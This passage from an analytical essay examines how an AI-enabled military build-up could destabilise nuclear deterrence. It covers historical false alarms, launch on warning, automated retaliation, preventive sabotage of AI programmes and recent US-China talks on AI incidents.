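| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine's missile, and nobody had passed on Norway's advance notice | Further tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia |

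American fighters took off in 1979 and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. In 1995, aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would use to authorise a launch. Historians disagree about how close these incidents came to war, and the 1995 alarm may have been less dangerous than early accounts claimed.

In all four cases, the people on duty had reason to doubt that an attack was likely. This doubt mattered as much as their sensors, as the calculation below shows. Suppose a country has two independent warning systems. Each detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The table gives the chance that an attack is really under way.

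| What the systems report | Calm day (one-in-a-million chance of attack) | Severe crisis (one-in-a-hundred chance of attack) |
|---|---|---|
| One system reports an attack, and the other has not yet reported | 1% | 99% |
| One system reports an attack, and the other sees nothing | 0.01% | 50% |

On a calm day, officers can dismiss an alarm that a second system does not confirm, but in the crisis the same evidence leaves them with even odds that the attack is real. The cross-checks that ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980 would be much less reassuring to a government that already expected the AI leader to attack.

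Petrov's reasoning would also be less safe. He doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. A state leading in AI might open its attack with a handful of very accurate missiles aimed at command posts, so detecting only a few would no longer be a sign of a false alarm.

AI could improve warning by comparing data from all the sensors at once, which could save the leader a few minutes. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on. The rival would also have to worry about tampering. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but that AI able to find software flaws could help the attacker confuse the system, delay it or make its owners trust it less. If the rival's technicians found an intruder in the warning network during a crisis, they might take it as the first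 step of an attack.

### How a rival could respond to the build-up

Enlarging its nuclear force is a rival's most obvious response and one of the least dangerous. The Pentagon's forecast of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 implies about 100 new ones a year. At that rate, China could add 400 in the four years an American shelter programme might take. But if the leading state's costs fell much faster than the rival's, a larger force might help the rival only temporarily.

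The rival could also make its existing weapons harder to find by sending submarines to sea or moving mobile missiles out of their bases. An opponent may read these moves as preparation for war. Kent argued that they are stabilising, because a state whose weapons are safe has less to lose by waiting, and he wanted both superpowers to make these moves early in a crisis. He and his colleagues also concluded, but decided not to advertise, that hidden weapons that violated an arms-control treaty could make a first strike less likely, because the enemy would know the weapons existed but be unable to target them.

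Delegating launch authority lets a country retaliate even after a strike on its leadership. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Delegation makes retaliation more certain after a surprise attack, but it gives more people the power to start a war by mistake, and they may know little about what is happening elsewhere.

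Automation would eliminate the delay. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" as a precedent. Such a system could wait for evidence of nuclear explosions before firing, as the Soviet one was apparently meant to, or it could fire on a warning alone. A system that waited for explosions would not have fired during any of the four false alarms, while one that fired on warning might have started a war in 1983. But waiting would mean losing the weapons destroyed in the attack, so a rival with vulnerable missiles would be tempted to choose a system that fires on warning, despite the greater danger.

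Rendall and colleagues note that not all analysts expect AI to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures could thwart even superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues add that states might become quicker to launch even if their fears of a first strike were unjustified. Pimpale similarly expects governments to shorten their decision times and rely on launch on warning before the leader in AI has finished any of its large military projects.

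### Visible construction and hidden software

A rival could follow much of the build-up by satellite. Tunnelling machines would leave spoil heaps, new factories would appear far from towns, and interceptors would need rocket launches to reach orbit. On the earlier estimates, the work would take two to five years. That would give the rival time to build missiles or negotiate, but a frightened government could also use it to consider attacking.

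Software alone can change the balance in ways that are hard to see from outside. If the leading state removed the 30-second human check before its orbiting interceptors fired, a force built to stop ten solid-fuel missiles launched together could suddenly stop about 22. Another such change would be a new way of finding submarines in old sonar recordings.

Governments are used to counting weapons, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Each side could therefore believe it was stronger and enter a war expecting to win. One side might not know that its networks were already compromised.

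Hidden gains are hard to use for coercion, because the leader has to show what it can do to make the rival yield, and the rival can then look for a countermeasure. A secret method of tracking submarines is therefore more useful for an attack than for a threat. The rival would know this, so it might not take the lack of visible change as good evidence that it was safe. A government that can never tell whether it has fallen behind has a reason to keep its missiles on launch on warning permanently.

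### Attacking before the leader is ready

A state launches a pre-emptive attack when it thinks an enemy is about to strike. It launches a preventive attack earlier, because it expects its position to get worse. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they knew that American shipyards would soon give the US a much larger fleet.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, applies this logic to AI. They argue that merely pursuing a decisive weapon, which could include a missile defence able to stop all retaliation, might tempt rivals to act before they lose the chance. They note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme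 in the early 1960s.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that threatened states would prefer sabotage to nuclear war. A rival might corrupt an AI training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. If every power could do this to every other, none would dare to seek complete dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it already describes the leading AI powers' position.

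A rival would find sabotage more attractive than a preventive nuclear attack, as the loss figures used earlier help show. Suppose the rival would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and 50 by yielding if it expected further demands. If it sees a probability r that the leader's build-up will succeed and force it to yield, its expected loss from doing nothing is 50r. If it launched a preventive nuclear attack and the leader answered in kind, it would lose 100, which is worse than doing nothing even if the build-up is certain to succeed. Sabotage that halves r but carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear war has an expected loss of roughly 5 + 25r, which is lower than the loss from doing nothing once r is above 20 percent.

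A ruler who expected to die if he yielded might value the outcomes differently and choose war. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) considers leaders who strike first out of desperation rather than calculation. A simple comparison of losses would not describe them well. Still, the historical record is mildly encouraging. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly, and it let China test its first bomb in 1964.

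Sabotage would also have to come early. Pimpale warns that once the leader's lead is large enough, its most capable AI systems will already exist, and copies of them would survive the loss of a training site. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest putting AI infrastructure far from cities, so that an attack on it would kill fewer people. But if the leader spreads its computers over hundreds of sites to protect them from warheads, they also become harder to sabotage. The rival could then lose its best alternative to nuclear weapons just as its deterrent was weakening.

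### Warning and decision time in late 2026

A recent American mistake bears on decision time, although it involved no missile warning. Biddle's Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) describes the incident, which CNN first reported. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report. The report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's account, reposted by nuclear-news as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), adds that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air before officials looked into the report more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

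The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relies on four anonymous sources, and boarding a ship is several steps away from nuclear war. But officials have far more time to assess a ship than a missile, and they still caught the error only just before the operation. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. A president with ten minutes to decide would have little chance to ask how an analyst had produced a report.

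Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss such risks. The presidents' September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House also reportedly planned a separate dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

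In November Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Two years earlier, Xi and Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A working communication channel could help with an incident like that of 1995, since each side could announce rocket launches in advance and answer questions about an unexpected one. It would help less in a confrontation over the build-up, because a rival that feared a disarming strike would expect the leading state to deny that one was coming. Keeping a person in the launch decision does not allow more time for it, and a person can also launch on a false alarm.

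### Safer ways to build defences

Premise 7 looks more plausible if the rival has weapons that it does not need to fire quickly. Suppose 150 of its 400 warheads are on submarines that the leader cannot find. After the worst attack, at least 110 would still get past a defence that can stop 40, so the rival could ignore an ambiguous warning and wait. These submarines would also defeat premise 1 and remove most of the leader's hope of coercion, because the leader gains leverage only by threatening the kind of forces that let the rival wait.

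Kent and Thaler thought a small enough defence might protect both superpowers against accidental launches and attacks by third countries without undermining stability, but they judged that the American system then under consideration was probably too large. Even a modest defence, however, would look threatening to a rival that might have only 40 surviving warheads.

A slow build-up would give the rival time to adjust, and sharing the technology might make adjustment unnecessary. Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union, but at the 1986 Reykjavik summit Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share its oil equipment or dairy machinery. Kent and his colleagues found that two states could in principle move together from mutual vulnerability to mutual protection if their remaining offensive weapons could survive an attack. But equal defences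 would not always be stable during the transition. With the forces of the 1980s, the United States would have had to build its defences nearly twice as fast as the Soviet Union to avoid giving Moscow a reason to strike first.

A country leading in AI would find sharing even harder, because its software for spotting decoys would be useful only while it stayed secret. If both countries became safe from each other's missiles, the leader would also lose the coercive advantage that the seven premises are meant to establish.

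Limits on interceptors have a better record. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each country 200 interceptors at two sites, and a 1974 amendment cut this to 100 at one site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Pimpale suggests that a new treaty could cap interceptors, satellite constellations or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that the leading state would sign, because only the lagging state would gain.

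That may underestimate the danger to the leader. Suppose its build-up pushes the rival into launch on warning, which creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a mistaken launch that kills 50 million people. The expected toll would be 50,000 deaths a year, before counting any risk of deliberate war. A leader that took this danger seriously might give up some interceptors to persuade the rival to keep its missiles on lower alert.

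A cap on ground-based interceptors would also limit what hidden software could do. If each interceptor carries one kill vehicle, 100 of them can destroy at most 100 warheads, however good their guidance software is. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had fitted several kill vehicles to one booster. Orbiting interceptors would need a much tighter limit, because one that hits a missile during launch destroys every warhead on board.
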